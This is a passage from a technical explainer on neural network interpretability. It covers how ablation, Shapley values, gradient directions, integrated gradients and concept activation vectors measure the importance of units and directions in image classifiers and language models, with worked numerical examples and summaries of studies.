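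They tested the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, using sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient. The last column of the table shows how much of each method's damage remained under optimal ablation for the median attention head or MLP layer. The middle column comes from the Mistral 7B experiment, in which Pochinkov and colleagues also tried setting a unit to its most common value, which they call its peak.

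| Replacement | Accuracy of Mistral 7B with half its attention units replaced (Pochinkov and colleagues) | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (Li and Janson) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 48.0% | 11.1% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 17.9–27.0% | 17.7% |
| Peak | 51.3% | not tested |

For a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was avoidable. Zero ablation did much better on Mistral's attention units, probably because most of them have values distributed symmetrically around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak nearly coincide. MLP units that follow a ReLU can't have such a distribution because they are never negative. Resampling did poorly in Mistral partly because the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text.

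Optimal ablation requires finding a new constant for every component and every task. Li and Janson do this by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The result also depends on a particular definition of importance. A unit that always has the value 5 on the chosen inputs will score zero, because the best constant is 5, even if the network would fail without it. A better constant doesn't help in the redundancy example either, where removing any one unit already does no damage.

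### Removing groups and averaging over them

To account for redundancy, we can remove several units at once. The *interaction* between two units is the effect of removing both minus the sum of their separate effects. For a larger group, the interaction is the effect of removing the whole group minus the sum of the separate effects and the interactions within all smaller subgroups. In the redundancy example, the separate effects and the pairwise interactions are all zero, and the three-way interaction is 1.

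An experimenter who doesn't know which units belong together has to search a very large number of combinations. A layer of 768 units contains 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples. In the redundancy example, even testing every pair would find nothing.

The search takes far less computation when part of the group is already known. Earlier work on GPT-2 small identified three attention heads that supply the recipient's name and eight others that can act as backups. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three main heads changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57. Removing them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

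Conditional co-ablation removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once with the three main heads already missing, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This takes about two runs per candidate head for each input. When a documented backup and another head are picked at random, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. The figure fell to about 40% when the experimenters started by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on removing the right heads first.

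Gong and colleagues call the backups dormant. Ahmad and colleagues studied the same task and disagree, because seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule, and all seven already opposed the signal in the intact model. Either way, the single-head scores understate the group's effect. Conditional co-ablation also needs a large enough starting set. In the redundancy example, if only unit 1 is removed at the start, also removing unit 2 doesn't change the output, because unit 3 still keeps it at 1.

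*Shapley values* avoid having to choose a starting set by averaging over all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. For a layer, we remove all the units one at a time and record how much the output drops at each step. A unit's Shapley value is its average drop over every possible order of removal. In the redundancy example, the output drops by 1 when the last unit is removed and doesn't drop before then. Each of the three units is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values add up to the full drop.

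Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the network with every possible subset of units, which takes 8 runs for three units but about 10²³¹ for 768. Experimenters can estimate the values from a sample of random orders, but 1,000 orders of 768 units would take 768,000 runs on every input. Around half of the units are already missing in a typical run, so a unit's Shapley value reflects its effect in networks with many units removed as well as in the intact one. The choice of replacement value also matters more than it does when removing one unit, because a typical run replaces hundreds of units.

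For a linear read-out, a unit's Shapley value equals its ordinary ablation score, because removing the unit changes the output by the same amount whichever other units are already gone. In the dilution example, each of the 100 units still has a value of 0.1. In the misplacement example, the Shapley values for A are still 0.84 for unit 1 and 0.16 for unit 2. Removing both units together eliminates A, but it also eliminates B.

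## Experiments on single units in trained networks

Many units in trained image classifiers respond strongly to one kind of image, such as photographs that contain beds. From 2018 onwards, several research groups removed units from trained networks to test whether these selective units matter most to the network's decisions. Their results seemed to conflict at first, but much of the disagreement arose because the groups measured different things.

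### Class selectivity and average damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored each unit by its *class selectivity*, using an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit with means of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and so does a unit with means of 0.3 and 0.1, because the index doesn't depend on the unit's overall activity.

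Researchers tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured the rise in test loss, the network's average error on the test images.

In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had very little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this correlation came from the early layers, where Chen and colleagues later found that selective units had more potential substitutes. In the later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective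 ones.

The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class and so counts this information. Mutual information also predicted damage poorly. They concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading, but cautioned that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features. For example, a unit that detects wheels would respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so it could detect wheels very well and still have modest class selectivity.

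They mainly wanted to know why some networks generalise to new images while others only memorise the training set. To force some networks to memorise, they shuffled a fraction of the training labels. They then used *cumulative ablation*, removing more and more units in random order and tracking accuracy on the training images. The accuracy of the memorising networks fell sooner. Networks trained on correct labels showed a similar pattern. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that generalised best withstood the removals better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varying training settings, the rank correlation between robustness to removal and test accuracy was 0.914.

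When memorising networks were trained with dropout, their accuracy held steady until the experimenters had removed about the same fraction of units as dropout had disabled in training, and then dropped quickly. Morcos and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that a network can withstand dropout if information is copied to a few extra units, and that training does not encourage more copies than that requires.

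Morcos and colleagues defined the "single directions" of their title as the activity of one unit or of any linear combination of units, but they only ablated units. To test other directions, they added random noise to all the units at once, and found that memorising networks were again more sensitive. This noise shows how well a network tolerates perturbations in arbitrary directions, but it doesn't remove any particular combination of units. The comparison between selectivity and importance didn't include combinations either. Dilution could therefore have hidden the importance of any variable spread over many units.

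In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting feature maps to their means hurt performance more than setting them to zero, which is why Morcos and colleagues used zero throughout. Li and Janson found that zero was the more damaging value in GPT-2 small, so neither value is less damaging in every network.

### Damage to particular classes

Average accuracy over all classes can hide a severe drop in one of them. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single-unit ablations but recorded accuracy separately for each class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, a newer convolutional network, and trained each on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of place.

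One unit in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 equally large classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

Other units had effects similar to the bed unit's. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues removed the units in the last convolutional layer one at a time. More than half of these removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Each removal also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, which offset part of the decline.

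Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier result that ablating more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. But when they looked only at the worst-hit class for each unit, ablating more selective units did more damage. Selectivity also partly predicted which class would be hit worst. They fitted a simple classifier to units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others, trained from different random starting weights. Given a unit's selectivity for every class, the classifier identified the worst-hit class out of 365 for 38% of the units, which is far better than guessing.

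So the selective units were contributing to decisions in the intact network, but an average over hundreds of classes was too coarse to detect it. The network could still recognise many bedrooms without the bed unit, so the result doesn't restore the idea that each class has its own unit.

### Removing small groups

Zhou and colleagues tested how many units a class depends on by removing units greedily, at each step choosing the one whose removal would lower accuracy on that class the most. Averaged over all the Places classes, removing five units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

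Experimenters who pick the most damaging units and measure the damage on the same images will overstate it, because some units will have been picked by chance. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided this by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on new ones. They studied VGG-16, which is deeper than AlexNet and was also trained on the 365 kinds of place. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell its images from those of all other classes, so guessing would score 50%.

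For ski resorts, the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the ski-resort score from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows Bau and colleagues' results for removing larger groups.

| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other places (chance: 50%) | All 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
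| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and barely affected anything else. When only those 20 were kept, the network retained most of that ability but lost nearly all its others. Other classes behaved similarly. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

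This is some of the best evidence that units are useful elements for describing an image classifier. The network's evidence for each class was concentrated in about 4% of the layer, which is more than a local code would use but far less than an even spread over all 512 units. Single-unit scores were enough to find this group, since Bau and colleagues ranked the units by how much damage removing each one alone caused. This ranking would have failed if the units had been fully redundant, as in the earlier example where removing any one or two units had no effect.

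Bau and colleagues also intervened on units in networks that generate images. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing 20 units associated with trees erased more than half of the tree area, and the network filled the gaps with plausible views of the buildings behind. Activating 20 units associated with doors added doors in sensible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky or on a tree. The effect of these units therefore depended on the activity around them.

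In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) grouped units by their activity rather than by ablation scores. For each class and layer, they scored every unit on how much more active it was on that class than on other classes, and on how active it was overall. They used these two scores to divide the units into 16 equal groups on a four-by-four grid, then set one group at a time to zero. They measured damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the ImageNet classes. They also trained a linear probe on each group to see how well its activity identified the class.

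In AlexNet, the group of units that was both most selective and most active usually did far more damage when removed than neighbouring groups did. In one layer, removing it lowered the correct class by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking for photographs of bookcases. For juncos, a kind of bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer. The equivalent group also did the most damage in VGG-16 and two newer networks, though other groups also mattered in the newer ones. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak link between selectivity and damage because they ignored how active the units were.

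The probes worked well on the most selective groups, but also on units that were much less active on the target class than on other classes. Removing these less active units did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class.

This mismatch arises partly because the experiment replaces activations with zero. If a unit's activation is already close to zero on photographs of juncos, zeroing it can't change much. That low activation may still be informative to a probe, and perhaps to the network. Raising it to the unit's usual value on other classes might reveal an effect that zeroing misses. The experiment therefore gives good reason to consider a unit's activation when predicting the effect of zeroing it, but weaker evidence that units with low activation are unimportant.

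### Units compared with random directions

The damage to the worst-hit class should be compared with a baseline, because almost any disturbance, even a meaningless one, will tip a few borderline images into the wrong category and make the largest loss among 365 classes greater than zero. Zhou and colleagues obtained a baseline by ablating a random direction. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activation vectors, set one coordinate of the rotated vectors to zero and rotated back.

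In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random directions. Removing units also had a larger effect on overall accuracy, but the difference was tiny. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* had shown that units match labelled concepts better than rotated coordinates do. The ablations show that units also have more specific effects on the output than random directions do.

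We can see why by considering one variable that lies along a direction u. If no other variable is active, ablating a direction v removes a share (v·u)² of it. These shares add up to 100% over any complete set of perpendicular directions. If u is the axis of one unit, removing that unit eliminates the variable, and removing any other unit leaves it intact. After a random rotation of a 256-unit layer, each coordinate holds on average 1/256 of the variable, about 0.4%, and is very unlikely to hold a large share. The greater damage from ablating units therefore suggests that the variables relevant to particular classes lie closer to the unit axes than they would by chance.

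However, random directions are a weak baseline. The experiment did not test directions computed specifically for bedrooms, and perturbing one of these might do more damage than perturbing the bed unit or any random direction. The experiment therefore supports unit axes over arbitrary axes, but does not show whether unit axes are the best available.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Radford and colleagues described a "sentiment neuron" in a language model they trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews. The model was a recurrent network, a design that reads text in sequence and was common before transformers. The activity of this single unit strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative.

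In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest tested how much the classification of reviews depended on the sentiment neuron. They ran each review through the model, recorded the activity of the model's units at the end of the text, and trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from these values. They then trained new classifiers without the sentiment neuron, and others on the sentiment neuron alone.

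| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon products | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the neuron, accuracy rose by 0.11 points on the first collection of reviews and fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points on the others. Differences this small are weak evidence about an individual unit. On the first collection, for instance, Donnelly and Roegiest got their highest accuracy, 92.15%, by leaving out a different unit that predicted sentiment barely better than chance.

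They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the sentiment neuron alone. The model's other units must therefore carry a good deal of information about sentiment. Still, comparing 100 units with one favors the 100. The neuron is clearly unusual, since on its own it came within 3.3 points of the full set of units on every collection.

Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after every removal, so it could draw the same information from other units. Their experiment measured whether the removed unit's information was available elsewhere, and was not an ablation of the language model. Suppose two units both equal x, and a classifier computes 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second. If we zero the first unit and leave the classifier alone, its output drops from x to 0.1x, which measures how far the classifier relied on that unit. If we retrain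 the classifier, it can give the second unit a weight of 1 and recover x exactly, because the second unit carries the same information.

Even without retraining, the experiment would have tested only the classifier, a separate program that reads the language model's activity. To test whether the language model itself relies on the neuron, an experimenter would have to hold the neuron's value fixed while the model runs and see whether the model's predictions change. Tigges and colleagues later ran this kind of test on a sentiment direction in a transformer. The results for the sentiment neuron show that information about sentiment was redundant, but they do not establish the neuron's causal role in the language model.

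### Training networks without selective units

An ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by controlling selectivity during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity

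Training penalises selective units when α is negative and encourages them when α is positive. The experiment included 20 networks for each value of α, each trained from a different random starting point.

In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was below about 0.10. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting that Leavitt and Morcos tried.

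A network could in principle satisfy the penalty by storing the same selective variables along directions other than the unit axes. In one of two checks for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the activity of penalised and ordinary networks using canonical correlation analysis, which gives the same result even if the activity is rotated. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activity.

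Second, they searched each layer for the linear combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. The stronger the penalty, the less selective the best combinations were, which also suggests that selectivity really fell. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the best combinations stayed about as selective whatever the penalty. This makes sense near the output, where the network has to separate the classes to score them. It also shows how a network could keep class information readily available in combinations of units while training penalizes selectivity in individual units.

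These results show that image classifiers can work well without highly class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still depend on the ones it has. The conclusion may also apply only to class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more harm than removing less selective ones.

More common training choices also affect how much individual units matter. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing any one unit in that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class. Removing units from the layer below did more damage than before. Batch normalisation, which rescales activity during training, also reduced the damage from removing single units. Two networks that perform the same task with similar accuracy can therefore give quite different results when single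 units are removed.

### Units in current language models

Many researchers stopped analysing language models by their units because so many units are polysemantic. They turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which are trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that it would be prudent to explore units fully first. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour, and compared the number of units a circuit needs with the number of dictionary directions it needs.

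The behaviour was the agreement between subject and verb. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a language model should prefer "have" to "has". The measure m is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. Arora and colleagues ranked the components by their estimated effect on m, put the highest-ranked ones in the circuit, and tested it on new sentences in two ways. In the first test, they kept the circuit running and set every other component of the same kind to its mean:

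faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

Here m(none) is the result with all the components at their means. In the second test, they set the circuit's components to their means and left everything else unchanged. The same formula, with m(everything except the circuit) in place of m(circuit only), gives a number they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

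Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, and the difference falls to 0 when every component is set to its mean. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.4, the completeness is 0.1. The completeness test can reveal the redundancy that makes single-unit ablation misleading, because any backups left outside the circuit would keep the logit difference high after the circuit is removed.

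In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, a circuit of about 200 MLP units came close to perfect scores on both tests. A circuit built from sparse autoencoder directions needed about as many components. The method for ranking units was one of two choices that made them competitive. With integrated gradients, an older method, the unit circuits had to be somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits. A newer method, RelP, removed this difference.

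The other choice was to build circuits from the units inside the MLP rather than the coordinates of its output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This fits the earlier argument about privileged axes, which applies to the MLP's internal units but not to its output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found the same advantage in two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

The distinction between units and directions is also less sharp here, because each unit inside the MLP corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. The unit has a fixed vector of output weights, and it adds this vector, multiplied by the unit's value, to the stream. The comparison suggests that the directions already built into the MLP's weights describe this behaviour about as compactly as those that a sparse autoencoder learns. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the units also reproduce the layer's activity exactly.

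"Sparse" in this study means that a behaviour depends on few of the available components, whether or not each one has a clear meaning. One of the highest-ranked units for the "secretaries" type of sentence takes negative values on plural subjects in English and, less consistently, positive values on what appear to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. An automatic description of the unit's positive values mentions only the Portuguese word "podem". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many units for a person to interpret easily.

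The count of 200 includes units at every depth that help to detect the subject's number, carry it forward or choose the verb, and counts the same unit again at each position in the sentence. The comparison therefore does not show that the model stores grammatical number in 200 separate units. A single direction fitted to the difference between singular and plural might control the choice of verb with fewer changes, but the comparison did not include one. It also covers only one grammatical rule, in four types of sentence.

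A second experiment tested whether the units in a circuit had the effects their descriptions implied. Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 units with large estimated effects and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted by hand into six groups. Multiplying a group's activity by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. The result shows that some units have interpretable effects, but it doesn't show how common such units are, because the researchers selected these units by hand.

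Even in large language models, a single unit can sometimes have a decisive effect. Arora and colleagues studied a unit whose automatic description linked it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They scaled its activity between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same type, and for most questions they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. They found the unit with RelP, which uses gradients to estimate every unit's effect for a given input in one backward pass, rather than by ablating units one at a time. Llama 3 8B also depended heavily on a single unit in Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task.

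## Choosing a direction with the gradient

Arora and colleagues used gradients to rank units one at a time. An experimenter can also move the whole activation vector along the gradient, which changes every unit at once, each in proportion to its effect on the output.

### The steepest direction

Let f(h) be the output score and g its gradient at h. A short step of length ε along a direction v changes the score by about ε times the directional derivative:

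f(h + εv) ≈ f(h) + ε g·v

Because v has length one, g·v equals ‖g‖ cos θ, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and θ is the angle between g and v. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when v points the same way as g. So among steps of length ε, the step along v = g/‖g‖ gives the largest first-order increase, ε‖g‖.

A step of length ε along the gradient changes the score by ε‖g‖, and a step of the same length on unit i alone changes it by ε|g_i|, so the gradient direction has an advantage of ‖g‖/|g_i|. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 units and read-out weights of 0.1, ‖g‖ is 1 and the advantage is 10. A step of length 1 changes the output by 0.1 if it moves one unit, and by 1 if it moves all 100 units by 0.1 each. The advantage over the most sensitive unit is at most √n in a layer of n units, which this example reaches, and it falls to 1 if the score depends on a single unit.

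Removing the direction in that layer did 100 times as much damage as removing one unit. A factor of 10 comes from step length, because directional ablation moved h by 10 and single-unit ablation moved it by 1. The other factor of 10 comes from the steeper slope.

By definition, the gradient is the direction in which a small step of a given size raises f the most. This is true even in an untrained network, so a large effect on f doesn't show that the network stores a variable along that direction. Suppose the score is A + B in the rotated code, where A lies along (0.6, 0.8) and B along (0.8, −0.6). The gradient is (1.4, 0.2), halfway between the two directions, and a step along it raises A and B equally, so it doesn't isolate either variable.

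### From a gradient to an intervention

The full procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose a scalar score, a layer and a set of inputs. For a language model, the score is often the difference between two logits.
2. Run each input through the network and backpropagate from the score to h, which gives one gradient per input.
3. Keep these gradients separate or average them into one.
4. Divide by the length to get v = g/‖g‖.
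5. Add αv to h, or remove the component of h along v. An averaged direction needs new inputs here, since it may fit peculiarities of the inputs that produced it.
6. Run the later layers again and record the actual change in the score, which may differ from the predicted α g·v.
7. Repeat with a matched random control.

The gradient does not give a direction for every score. Experimenters often measure a perturbation by how far it moves the model's predictions from their original values. This distance is zero without a perturbation and positive otherwise, so it has its minimum at h, and its gradient there is zero.

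Adding and removing the same v can also give very different results. With g = (3, 4) and h = (4, −3), the score is 0 and h has no component along the gradient, so removing the gradient direction changes nothing. Adding one unit of it raises the score by 5. Removing a direction changes the score only if h has a component along it and the score depends on that component, so the most damaging direction to remove lies halfway between the directions of h and g. Here it is (0.99, 0.14), and removing it lowers the score from 0 to −12.5.

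### What counts as a step of equal size

The derivation compared steps of equal length, and length depends on the scale of each unit. An experimenter can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's output. Rescaling the first unit this way changes a gradient of (3, 4) to (0.3, 4). The steepest direction then moves from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.07, 1.00), which hardly involves the first unit.

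The steepest step depends on how size is defined. The table shows the steepest step of size 1 for the gradient (3, 4) under each definition. The last row assumes that the units vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1.

| Measure of size | Steepest step | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Largest change in any unit | (1, 1) | 7 |
| Sum of the changes in all units | (0, 1) | 4 |
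| Length in standard deviations | (0.99, 0.01) | 3.03 |

In the third row, the steepest step changes a single unit, whatever the gradient. Perturbing a single unit is therefore optimal if size means the total change summed over units. The case for moving along a direction depends on measuring size by length, because many small changes then have a smaller size than one large change with the same total.

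The last row accounts for how much each unit normally varies. A step of 1 in the second unit would be ten standard deviations, far outside its usual range. For units that vary together, the steepest step under this measure is proportional to Σg, where Σ is their covariance matrix. Rescaling the units changes which direction is steepest, but it doesn't change the first-order effect of a particular change δ, which is g·δ.

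### Averaging over inputs

Gradients from different inputs can cancel when averaged. If the score is the product of two units, the gradient is (1, 2) at h = (2, 1) and (−1, −2) at h = (−2, −1). The average is zero, although the score is equally sensitive at both points. Dividing the length of the average gradient by the average length of the individual gradients shows how much they cancel. The ratio is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely.

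Squaring g·v before averaging avoids the cancellation. In this example, the direction v that maximises the average of (g·v)² is (0.45, 0.89), which lies along the same line as both gradients. But squaring removes the sign, so an experimenter still has to work out for each input which way along the line raises the score.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) uses squared derivatives at a single input to combine how strongly the input moves a unit with how strongly that unit moves the output. A unit that could change the output but hardly responds to the input therefore gets a low score. In toy networks with at most six hidden units, the dominant direction moved to different units when a change in the input saturated some of them. Averaging over both inputs would have hidden this shift.

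### Step size

Small and large steps can measure different properties of a network. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) added random noise after every layer of image classifiers and ran each image many times. With a little noise, the results depended on the image. At a noise level of 0.2, one network still recognised a typical horse but began to label an unusual one as a bird or an aeroplane.

With a lot of noise, the predictions stopped depending on the image. Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting each activation into a noise term, which grows with the noise level, and a remainder that stays within a fixed bound, so the noise term eventually dominates. They studied random noise rather than gradient directions, but very large steps along a gradient could also leave the input with little influence on the output. The result would then reveal little about how the network processed the input.

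### Saturation and gradients along a path

In the redundancy example, where the output is min(1, h_1 + h_2 + h_3) and every unit has the value 1, the gradient fails to detect the units' effect on the output, just as single-unit ablation does. The gradient is zero, so it gives no direction to move along.

*Integrated gradients* repair this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual values. For a straight path from a baseline h° to h, unit i receives

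IG_i = (h_i − h°_i) × average of ∂f/∂h_i along the path

With a baseline of zero, all three units rise together. Each unit's gradient is 1 until the units reach 1/3, where their sum reaches 1, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 1/3, so each unit gets a score of 1/3, the same as its Shapley value. The averaged gradient also gives a direction with equal weights on the three units, and removing the component along it lowers the output to 0.

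The scores always add up to f(h) − f(h°), a property called completeness. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at a single point doesn't guarantee this. If a unit with activation 1.1 feeds the function max(0, h − 1), the output is 0.1, but the gradient times the activation is 1.1. The path average gives 0.1, because the gradient is zero for most of the path.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define a version for hidden units called *conductance*. The path runs through the input instead, for example from a black image to the actual photograph. If y is the unit's value and α is the fraction of the path covered, its conductance is

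∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) (dy/dα) dα

At each point on the path from the baseline to the photograph, conductance multiplies the output's sensitivity to the unit by the rate at which the unit is changing, then adds up the results. Conductance is also complete across a layer, meaning that the values for all the layer's units add up to the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline. Every activation vector along this path is produced by some blend of the two images, which might not be true of a straight path through activation space. However, a half-darkened photograph may still be an unusual input.

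Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs in an ImageNet classifier with 5,484 filters (feature maps), which are the units here. For each photograph, they selected ten filters and compared several importance scores with the damage from removing each filter. The correlation with damage was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They point out that removing filters one at a time favours gradient times activation, because it is the first-order estimate of the effect of that removal.

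Conductance did better on groups of filters. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's prediction. Removing the ten filters with the highest *internal influence*, an earlier path-based score that doesn't account for how much the unit changes, altered the prediction for only 5 of the 100 photographs. In another test, classifiers were trained to distinguish between five classes using only five filters. Over four sets of classes, accuracy was 68.9% with filters chosen by conductance and 56.9% with filters chosen by gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%.

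The single-point gradient is adequate for predicting the effect of removing one unit, but averaging gradients along a path helps when units are redundant or saturated. Averaging requires many backward passes and a baseline, and choosing the baseline raises the same difficulty as choosing a replacement value for ablation.

### Directions from examples, scored by the gradient

The steepest direction often has no obvious meaning. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which derives a direction from examples of a concept and uses the gradient only to measure that direction's effect.

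To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an experimenter collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activation vectors apart. The *concept activation vector* v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. For each zebra photograph, the experimenter computes the directional derivative g·v, where g is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. If three photographs have gradients of (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the derivatives are 5, 0.6 and −0.8, and the score is 2/3.

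Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if neither represents a concept. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected "dotted" for zebras despite its high score. Striped textures mattered for zebras and red for fire engines, as expected, but "female" strongly influenced the class "apron".

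To check the scores against an approximately known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The proportion of wrong captions differed between the training sets. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers their reliance on it varied with the proportion of wrong captions. TCAV scores closely matched both patterns. When 50 people used saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

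The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the score unstable for concepts with little real influence. More examples make the concept vector more precise, but if the true derivative is zero, the estimate still falls on either side of zero by chance. The paper replaces the 0 or 1 that each derivative adds to the count with a smooth function of the derivative that is near ½ when the derivative is near zero. *CEBaB* (2022), which adapts TCAV to language models, uses the size of the derivative directly.

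The vector itself can also mislead. Suppose a concept raises only the first unit, while unrelated noise raises or lowers both units together. A classifier can cancel the noise by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its vector is close to (0.71, −0.71). If the output equals the second unit's activation, the concept has no effect on the output, yet the directional derivative is −0.71 for every image. The TCAV score is 0, which would suggest that the concept consistently lowers the output. Retraining the classifier wouldn't reveal the error because the same noise would recur. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports arbitrary TCAV scores from this kind of mismatch. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that concept vectors can overlap with those of other concepts and depend on where in the image the concept appears.

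TCAV also measures only the output's slope at h and never runs the perturbed network, so it doesn't test whether the output keeps rising over a step of realistic size.

### How well the linear estimate holds

The most direct evidence comes from *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and measures the change in the score. *Attribution patching* estimates the same change as g·δ, where δ is the difference between the two activations. The actual change is

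f(h + δ) − f(h) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

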